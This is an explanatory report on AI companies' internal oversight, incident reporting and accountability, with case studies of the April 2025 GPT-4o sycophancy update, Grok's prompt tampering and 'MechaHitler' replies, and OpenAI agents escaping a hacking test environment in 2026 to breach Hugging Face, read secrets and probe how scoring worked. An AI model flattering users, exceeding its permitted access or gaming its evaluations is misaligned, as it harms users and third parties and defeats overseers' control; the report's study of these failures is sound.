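# Oversight failures at AI companies: risk to the public, outside accountability and incident reporting

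## How AI companies are supposed to oversee a chatbot in use

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini) use large language models. A company trains such a model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to be useful and to refuse certain requests. The model runs on servers the company controls, and users send it messages through an app or a website. It is called a deployed system because people outside the company can use it, but the company can still change its behaviour at any time.

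Internal oversight means the people, rules and checks a company uses to decide what its AI system may do, monitor it in use and correct it. External accountability means any way someone outside the company can demand an explanation, impose a penalty or order a change. Courts and regulators can do this, though usually after the fact. When a company changes its chatbot, generally only its own staff and directors are in a position to stop a bad change.

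In February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly active users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that internal figures put the total close to a billion by the middle of the year. More than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, so testing a change only in English covers a minority of users.

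When a company changes its chatbot, everyone who opens the app gets the same new model and standing instructions at once, unless the company chooses to hold the change back from some users. Suppose a change makes the chatbot go badly wrong for one user in a million each week. A tester who simulates 10,000 users for a week has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. Among 900 million real users, it would affect about 900 people a week. This is one reason why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names the number of users, alongside the cost of computing, as a possible measure for deciding which companies a rule should cover.

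### From proposal to release

A company that wants its chatbot to sound warmer can edit the system prompt or train the model further. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions, usually unseen by users, that the company gives the chatbot before every conversation. Adding an instruction to be encouraging is quick and leaves the model itself unchanged. Further training, or post-training, is slower. Staff collect examples or ratings of warmer answers and adjust the model until it produces such answers more often. This creates a new version of the model, whose behaviour may also have changed in ways nobody intended.

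A product or research team typically proposes a change to the chatbot and decides how to describe it. That description can hide risks. If the team describes making the chatbot warmer as a change in style, nobody may ask whether it will also agree more readily with a user who is losing touch with reality.

Engineers then test the model. They run evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with scored answers, and "red teams" try to provoke bad behaviour. What a company must test for depends partly on its safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sets out the company's own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, applies parts of that approach to new legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the newer document,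 covered models go through automated evaluations before release, and OpenAI compares the scores with levels set in advance. Expert red-teaming and outside evaluations can add to the evidence. OpenAI treats a single test of what a model can do as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get it to do more.

These tests target catastrophes. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The risks it defines include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. "Harmful manipulation" means things such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and expects to deal with much of it by monitoring after release. The Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion and leaves it to usage policies,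 investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The most formal tests would therefore miss a chatbot that flattered millions of people into slightly worse decisions. OpenAI may well test for flattery elsewhere, but the published procedure with named decision-makers is not aimed at it.

The change must then be reviewed and approved before it takes effect on the live system, a rule engineers call change control. OpenAI's steps for a major model launch are public. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its view. The leadership appoints the group's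 members for one-year terms. OpenAI sometimes holds a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) covers that delay.

How companies oversee smaller changes is much less clear. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. For models under EU law, it also reconsiders its risk report after a serious incident, or if further training materially changes what the model can do, or if new uses or integrations materially raise the risk. The document does not mention system prompts. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, one developer writes that it may repeat red-team tests after changes to infrastructure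 or application code, but does not commit to doing so. Oversight of the hypothetical edit about warmth would therefore probably depend on ordinary engineering practice, such as having a second engineer read the new line before it goes live. If the software accepts unreviewed edits, one employee with access can skip that check and change the chatbot for everybody in minutes.

A careful company releases a new model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes research in closed test environments, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. It can then release the new version to a small share of the public and compare the results with those of everyone else. The product team usually reviews this comparison. A 1% trial of ChatGPT would include about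 nine million people, more than enough to reveal a rare fault if the company measures the right thing. Ratings and return visits may not reveal harm, because people can enjoy a warmer chatbot that is harming them.

### Watching, escalating and undoing

Monitoring starts once the public has the new version. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is needed because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every substantial harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Fast automated filters screen messages and answers as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine what the filters flagged, and other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for patterns the fast filters cannot detect. People handle the remaining alerts, and there can be a lot of them. With a false-alarm rate of one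 in a thousand, a billion messages would produce a million mistaken flags. Lowering the sensitivity reduces the work but misses more real cases.

Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for harm to a chatbot's users, because a server crash appears in the logs, while a person who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may leave no record except a conversation that looks normal. After its own models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI widened its monitoring to most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

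What the monitors should look for depends on what counts as an incident. In the plain sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes them, while the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only actual harm. The legal definitions are mostly narrower still. Sidhu and colleagues also raise a counting problem that is acute for a mass-market product, which is whether a faulty update that injures people in a thousand separate conversations is one incident or a thousand.

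Escalation means passing a signal to someone with the power to act on it. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, signals may come from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident, grade its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then look for the root cause and contain the damage. Afterwards OpenAI "may" conduct a retrospective "if needed". Many companies call this a post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong and what the company will change. The process is weakest at the first judgement, because a support worker who reads a complaint as one customer's odd experience closes the ticket without telling anyone more senior.

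Rollback means restoring the earlier version. For a system prompt, this can be done by deleting a sentence, but for a retrained model, the company must still have the old one ready to serve users. Whoever runs the response will normally need approval from the product's managers, who may hesitate because customers are used to the new version and the evidence of harm is still limited. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no condition under which OpenAI must withdraw a model it has already released. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on the chatbot's advice.

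### The layers above the product team

The people who build a product are badly placed to judge it alone, so large organisations have others oversee them. The standard scheme is the "three lines of defence", which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes as the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the scheme to AI, and *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) later sets it out for an AI provider. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system, which manages its own risks. The second is a risk management department, which checks and counterbalances the first. The third is internal audit, which independently verifies the work of both. The scheme's value depends on independence, because a risk officer who needs the product chief's approval for a budget or a promotion is a weak check on the product chief.

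OpenAI does not describe its structure in these terms, but its parts roughly match them. Its research and product teams are the first line. The second includes the Safety Advisory Group, legal and compliance staff who review whether the company keeps to its framework, and specialists in particular risks. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the division of the work by subject is not in dispute. OpenAI named leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. None of these subjects covers the everyday effect of a chatbot on the person using it. Constantin also worried that no single team now has the whole picture, which OpenAI's arrangement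 leaves to a single executive.

The third line is the hardest to find. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions outside audits of information security but no internal audit department that examines safety decisions. OpenAI's board must have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, has reviewed those agreements. The committee still needs someone to do the checking for it, and outsiders may do some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that lets four research organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

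OpenAI has two boards at the top. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group, and can appoint and replace its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety. Its early work included a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, described in OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He reported no pushback. The group Not For Private Gain counts this in the committee's favour, but found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff for overseeing the business.

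The committee is also less independent than the existence of two separate boards suggests. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He and Kolter attend the business's board meetings only as non-voting observers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, the Foundation's other nine directors all sit on the business's board as well. OpenAI has also not made public what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, according to Not For Private Gain, so an outsider cannot tell whether the committee would have any say over an edit that makes ChatGPT warmer.

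### Four ways oversight fails

Internal oversight can break down in four ways, each with its own remedy.

- No rule exists. The company treats the edit about warmth as a matter of style, and nothing obliges anyone to test how the new version answers a user in crisis. Everyone has followed procedure. The company has to write the missing rule, or someone outside has to make it do so.
- The rule is bypassed. A second person was supposed to approve the edit, and an employee put it live alone. Another written policy would add little here. What helps is software that refuses unreviewed changes, along with a log of who made them.
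- A warning is overruled. A tester objects, and somebody with the authority to do so releases the change anyway. This can be entirely within the rules, as OpenAI's provision for its leadership shows, and sometimes the tester is wrong. Whether it was a failure depends on what the decision-maker knew and what reasons they gave, so it matters a great deal whether anyone wrote them down.
- The problem is never detected. The tests were clean and nobody objected, but people came to harm and the company heard nothing, or heard it from a journalist. Better measurement helps, and so does an easy way for users and their families to report what happened.

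Real cases can fit more than one description. If a company says its tests missed a problem, it is describing a failure of detection. If it later emerges that two testers had said the new version felt wrong, the same event becomes an overruled warning, which is much more embarrassing for the company. To settle which description is right, an investigator needs the record of what changed, who approved it and who objected. Sidhu and colleagues say that, for this purpose, a company should preserve records of modifications after release and the routes for approval and escalation, among other things. In most cases, the company whose conduct is in question initially holds those records.

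## Why a company may oversee less than the public needs

When deciding whether to pay for another safety review, a company that considers only its own finances will compare the cost with what it stands to lose if its chatbot does harm. Its users may stand to lose far more. Economists developed a model of this gap for car accidents and factory pollution, and it applies fairly well to chatbots, with some important exceptions.

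### The care model

In the model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does. Care means anything a company spends to make an accident less likely, such as testers' time or a delayed launch. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that had to pay for all the harm would face the same total cost and choose the same x. A company that pays for only part of the harm will usually spend less on care.

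As an example with invented numbers, suppose a review of a chatbot update costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $10 million to $2 million, so the review saves society $8 million, or $6 million after paying for the review. But suppose the company bears only a tenth of any harm, through damages and lost customers, while users bear the rest. The review then saves the company $0.8 million and costs it $2 million, so the company skips it. This can happen even if everyone involved is competent and knows the risk. The review would pay for itself only if the company bore at least a quarter of the harm.

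*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers two limits on the share of harm that the law can make a company pay for. Victims sue only with some probability q, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, y. The company therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the resulting harm, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If q is below 1 or the harm exceeds the assets, the company takes too little care.

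A large AI company can pay for most ordinary harms, though perhaps not for a catastrophe. A smaller one may run out of money before its victims collect anything. This became a practical worry when Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

For chatbots, q is probably the bigger problem. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of a harm of 100 from 100% to 1%, but suing costs the victim 200. No victim sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution and society loses 100. If victims were sure to sue, the injurer would take the precaution and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be 4. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people causes many losses that are each too small to take to court.

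Other harms are large but hard to trace. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people would have had a mental-health crisis anyway and a chatbot causes 30 more. If nothing distinguishes the cases, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is 30 in 130, or 23%. All 130 people would lose in court, and the company would pay nothing. Under "proportional liability", the company would instead pay 23% of the harm in every case, which adds up to the harm in 30 cases. But the court would have to know how much the chatbot raised the risk, and the company holds much of the data needed to work that out.

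Under negligence, the usual legal rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court considers due. This somewhat strengthens the incentive to review. If the court would have expected the review in the example, a company that did it would owe nothing, while one that skipped it would be exposed to the full $10 million of expected harm. The break-even share falls from a quarter to a fifth, which is still twice the share the company bears. A court also has to be able to detect the lapse, and an outsider can rarely tell whether anyone reviewed a change to a system prompt.

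### Liability or regulation

A regulator can demand care before any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares regulation with liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

An AI company knows its own system better than an agency does, which favours liability over regulation. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets a single standard to suit the average risk. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. A rule that required the same review for a homework helper and a companion app would have this defect. Companies may also escape lawsuits, which favours regulation, because a regulator can require a review even if no victim could ever prove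 a case. It is less clear which approach costs less to run. A regulator costs money whether or not anything goes wrong. Liability costs arise only after harm, but they can be high. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives.

In the model, combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose without liability, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier companies above it. If lawsuits are too unlikely to push any company above the minimum, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation. It is hard to tell which case applies to chatbots, because the harms that never reach a court are also the hardest to count.

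Shavell also considers companies that underestimate the risk and so take even less care. In his analysis, the regulator has the information these companies lack. With chatbots, the regulator may have to get that information from the company, which may never have collected it.

Companies can also take too much care. If courts misjudge how careful companies were, a company may overspend on precautions to avoid a wrong verdict. A chatbot might then refuse harmless medical questions, which would hurt users as well as the company.

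### What a race adds

Suppose the review in the example also delays the update by a month, and the company expects to lose $5 million of business to rivals in that time. The review now costs the company $7 million, so it would choose the review only if it had to bear at least seven-eighths of the harm. Much of that $5 million is not a loss to society, because rivals earn it instead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for finding it as bad as a disaster.

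If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it to 60%.

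Knowing more can make this race more dangerous. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy can also be harmful. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint.

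Fudenberg and Koh also show when self-interest is enough to slow a race. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is worthwhile in their model because a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Bad advice to some of a chatbot's users would not do that, so the model offers little reason to expect restraint over everyday harms.

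Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two forces in the extended example, the business a slower company loses and the harm it doesn't bear. In the main scenario, three labs race through the last stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the resulting difference in the chance of catastrophe, and the harm the labs don't bear accounts for the rest. If the initial danger is lower, competition's share falls to 44%. Gan took the main inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the percentages are illustrative. The more useful result is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls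 and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in the model they keep racing.

People do not always race as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general taste for risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. The researchers had registered hypotheses about both effects in advance.

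In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, though that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The first result fits the idea that companies copy each other's shortcuts. But the players were individuals in a short game, with no safety team to object. They also bore the risk themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people treat harm to outsiders.

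*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the worst case of a race, in which companies cut spending on safety until winning is barely worthwhile. The chatbot market is less extreme, because several companies share it and a company that releases an update late seldom loses everything. OpenAI also accepted a delay when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also finds limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

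### Why companies may stay silent

A company has a similar reason not to tell the public about an incident. Reporting a fault brings the company bad press and may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as rivals who can check their own systems for the same fault.

According to a well-known argument, companies shouldn't be able to hide a bad record by staying silent. In a simple example, five companies had zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents last year, and each can easily prove its number. Customers can't tell them apart, so they assume that a silent company had the average number, two. The companies with zero and one therefore gain by publishing. Customers now assume that a silent company had three, so the company with two publishes, and then the company with three does. Only the company with four stays silent, and customers can infer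 that it had the most incidents. Economists call this "unraveling". If unraveling worked reliably for chatbots, the case for compulsory reports would be much weaker.

It depends on several conditions that chatbots may not meet. Customers must know that the company has the information. They can't tell a company that never looked for harm, and so has nothing to disclose, from one that is hiding what it found, which gives companies a reason not to look. Incident counts must also be comparable, but companies may count incidents differently. A company with good monitoring will also find more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so an honest count could make the most careful company look like the worst.

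Customers also need to be suspicious when a company stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied this in a simple laboratory game where one player could disclose information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, since they may never learn what a company left out.

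Finally, a company may not know how its audience will react if it discloses an incident. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that saying nothing can be the safest course when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A report of an incident might strike a business customer as honest but frighten a parent. Silence is not always a bad sign. Bond and Zeng cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out.

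In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. This is hard to reconcile with full unraveling, in which companies disclose even bad news because outsiders would assume worse from silence. A company that stays silent about an incident does risk looking worse if a journalist or a former employee reveals it later, so companies are probably most forthcoming about incidents that outsiders have already noticed or soon will.

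### Who rewards care

Harming customers is bad for business, and Shavell's survey sets out when this is enough to make companies careful. If customers can see how risky each company's product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one, and companies take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the industry's average risk, a company gains nothing by being safer than its rivals, and without liability it spends nothing on care. Chatbot users are probably closer to the second case, except after a scandal. Most ChatGPT users also pay no subscription, so they can leave but cannot insist on a lower price. Reputation should therefore protect people best against harms that make the news.

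Business customers have more power than consumers. A bank can test a chatbot before buying it and write security requirements into the contract. AI companies are therefore likely to check business products more strictly than consumer apps, and to focus more on data leaks, which hurt the bank, than on flattery, which mostly hurts someone else.

Investors care about harm that reduces profits, so they push the company to guard against the tenth of the loss that it bears and have little financial reason to worry about the nine tenths that fall on others. They may also want faster releases. They will probably press hardest about risks large enough to threaten the company's value, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth.

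An insurer could do better if it can observe how careful the company is. In Shavell's model, such an insurer charges a more careful client a lower premium, which restores the client's incentive to take care. An insurer that cannot observe care will typically sell only partial cover, so that the client still bears some of the loss. Either way, the insurer covers only what the client would have to pay, so harm that never leads to a claim has no effect on the premium. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent suggests that developers form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. The people doing the checking would then understand the technology, but they would also be competitors who might prefer not to look too closely at one another.

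Staff often know about a problem before any of these groups do. Skilled researchers can find other jobs, so a company that ignores their objections may lose them. If this pressure works, objections should lead to changes before a launch, and resignations should follow when they don't. The pressure is weaker when it comes from junior employees or from those whose shares in the company will be worth more after a successful release.

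The models assume p(x) is known, but a company changing a chatbot's tone may have no idea how likely harm is. They also mostly ignore motives other than profit, though some executives and researchers do care about the public, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. Finally, they treat the company as one person making one decision. A product manager whose bonus depends on weekly users may bear none of the cost of a lawsuit that arrives three years later, so the manager could skip the $2 million review even if the company would have to pay for all the harm.

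## What companies' own incident reports reveal

Much of what outsiders know about oversight failures comes from post-mortems that the companies write themselves. These accounts are most believable where the company admits something it could have kept quiet or gives dates that others can check. It is also useful to check whether the company kept its promises, since a company that has found the real fault should behave differently afterwards.

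### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes the model endorsing harmful statements.

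In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

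The update passed its tests. It generally scored well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and some of its staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process included no test for flattery.

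Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named flattery and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

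OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it did not mention the testers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had found that account "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the longer one of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The longer account showed that OpenAI had not only failed to detect the problem but had also overruled a warning from testers, although the warning was vague and a reasonable manager might have discounted it. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

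OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to let volunteers try a model early in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes the announcements, but they can check the other promises only when it blocks a launch and the public hears of it, as happened in September 2026.

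### Grok's two failures in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. According to an explanation xAI published the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. That person had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI had since reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

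This was a failure of change control, in which someone bypassed a required review. xAI did not name the person, publish the exact wording of the change or explain how it had gone through. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI also did not clarify at the time whether the same change had caused Grok's replies questioning the Holocaust death toll.

xAI also had reason to expect the problem. In February Grok had briefly ignored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed that episode on an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. So for three months before the May incident xAI had known that one person could alter the live chatbot alone.

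A worse failure began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI released an update that gave Grok obsolete instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem the next morning but did not disable the bot until the update had been live for 16 hours. It apologised late on Friday 11 July, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

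xAI had removed instructions and tested the results to identify the lines it thought were responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, and others told it to match the tone of a post and be engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok matched its tone. xAI gave much more technical detail than it had in May, but it did not explain who had approved the update or why obsolete instructions could still reach a deployed system.

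The July incident was an early test of the three promises xAI had made in May:

- xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It did publish prompts there. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the published history. He put this down to xAI's practice of updating the page by hand. xAI did post its next round of fixes in mid-July, as Willison (2025) recorded, and xAI still kept the collection public that October. The promise was partly kept, but a reader of the published prompts could not be sure they were the ones Grok was using.
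- xAI had promised extra checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review. It did not describe the July update as unauthorised. If the update went through review, the reviewers missed the problem, and if it didn't, xAI had broken its promise. The public account does not settle which.
- xAI had promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It dates its first sight of the bad replies to the morning after the update, and Grok kept posting into the afternoon. Perhaps few bad replies appeared overnight. Even so, a team with the authority to switch Grok off should have needed less time once it had seen them.

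### Models that escaped their tests, 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 began in testing, away from the public. AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it exercises in a closed environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models work as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment and broke into Hugging Face. They gained control of some of its servers, saw limited internal data and copied four private collections of code.

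OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on ChatGPT. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot treats its users, and better evidence of whether a company notices when its own models misbehave and how fast it acts.

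OpenAI had several chances to act before the breach. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking exercise where agents were using a message board of this kind. The staff on call advised that the exercise didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. The hacking exercises resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

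Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents got back onto the internet and nine since they began to compromise Hugging Face.

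OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts, but staff judged them minor, so this was only partly a failure of detection. Nothing suggests that staff broke a rule, and the remedies OpenAI announced imply that the rules were inadequate. The company is writing a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, and clarifying who can decide to pause or end an activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed the signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

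The public learned of the breach well before it learned of the missed warnings. On 21 July, a day after connecting its models to the breach, OpenAI (2026) disclosed their role and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That account left out the May sighting and the June alert. Three days later, Fortune (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about two days after Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The report includes the June decision to let the exercise continue and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

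OpenAI also let outsiders examine some of the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI described the agents as trying to steal the answers to their exercises, but the researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

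OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their text. The researchers reported no important removals beyond those they marked. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. They could establish what the agents did, but the public still depends on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and why they let the exercise continue.

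### What Anthropic found when it looked

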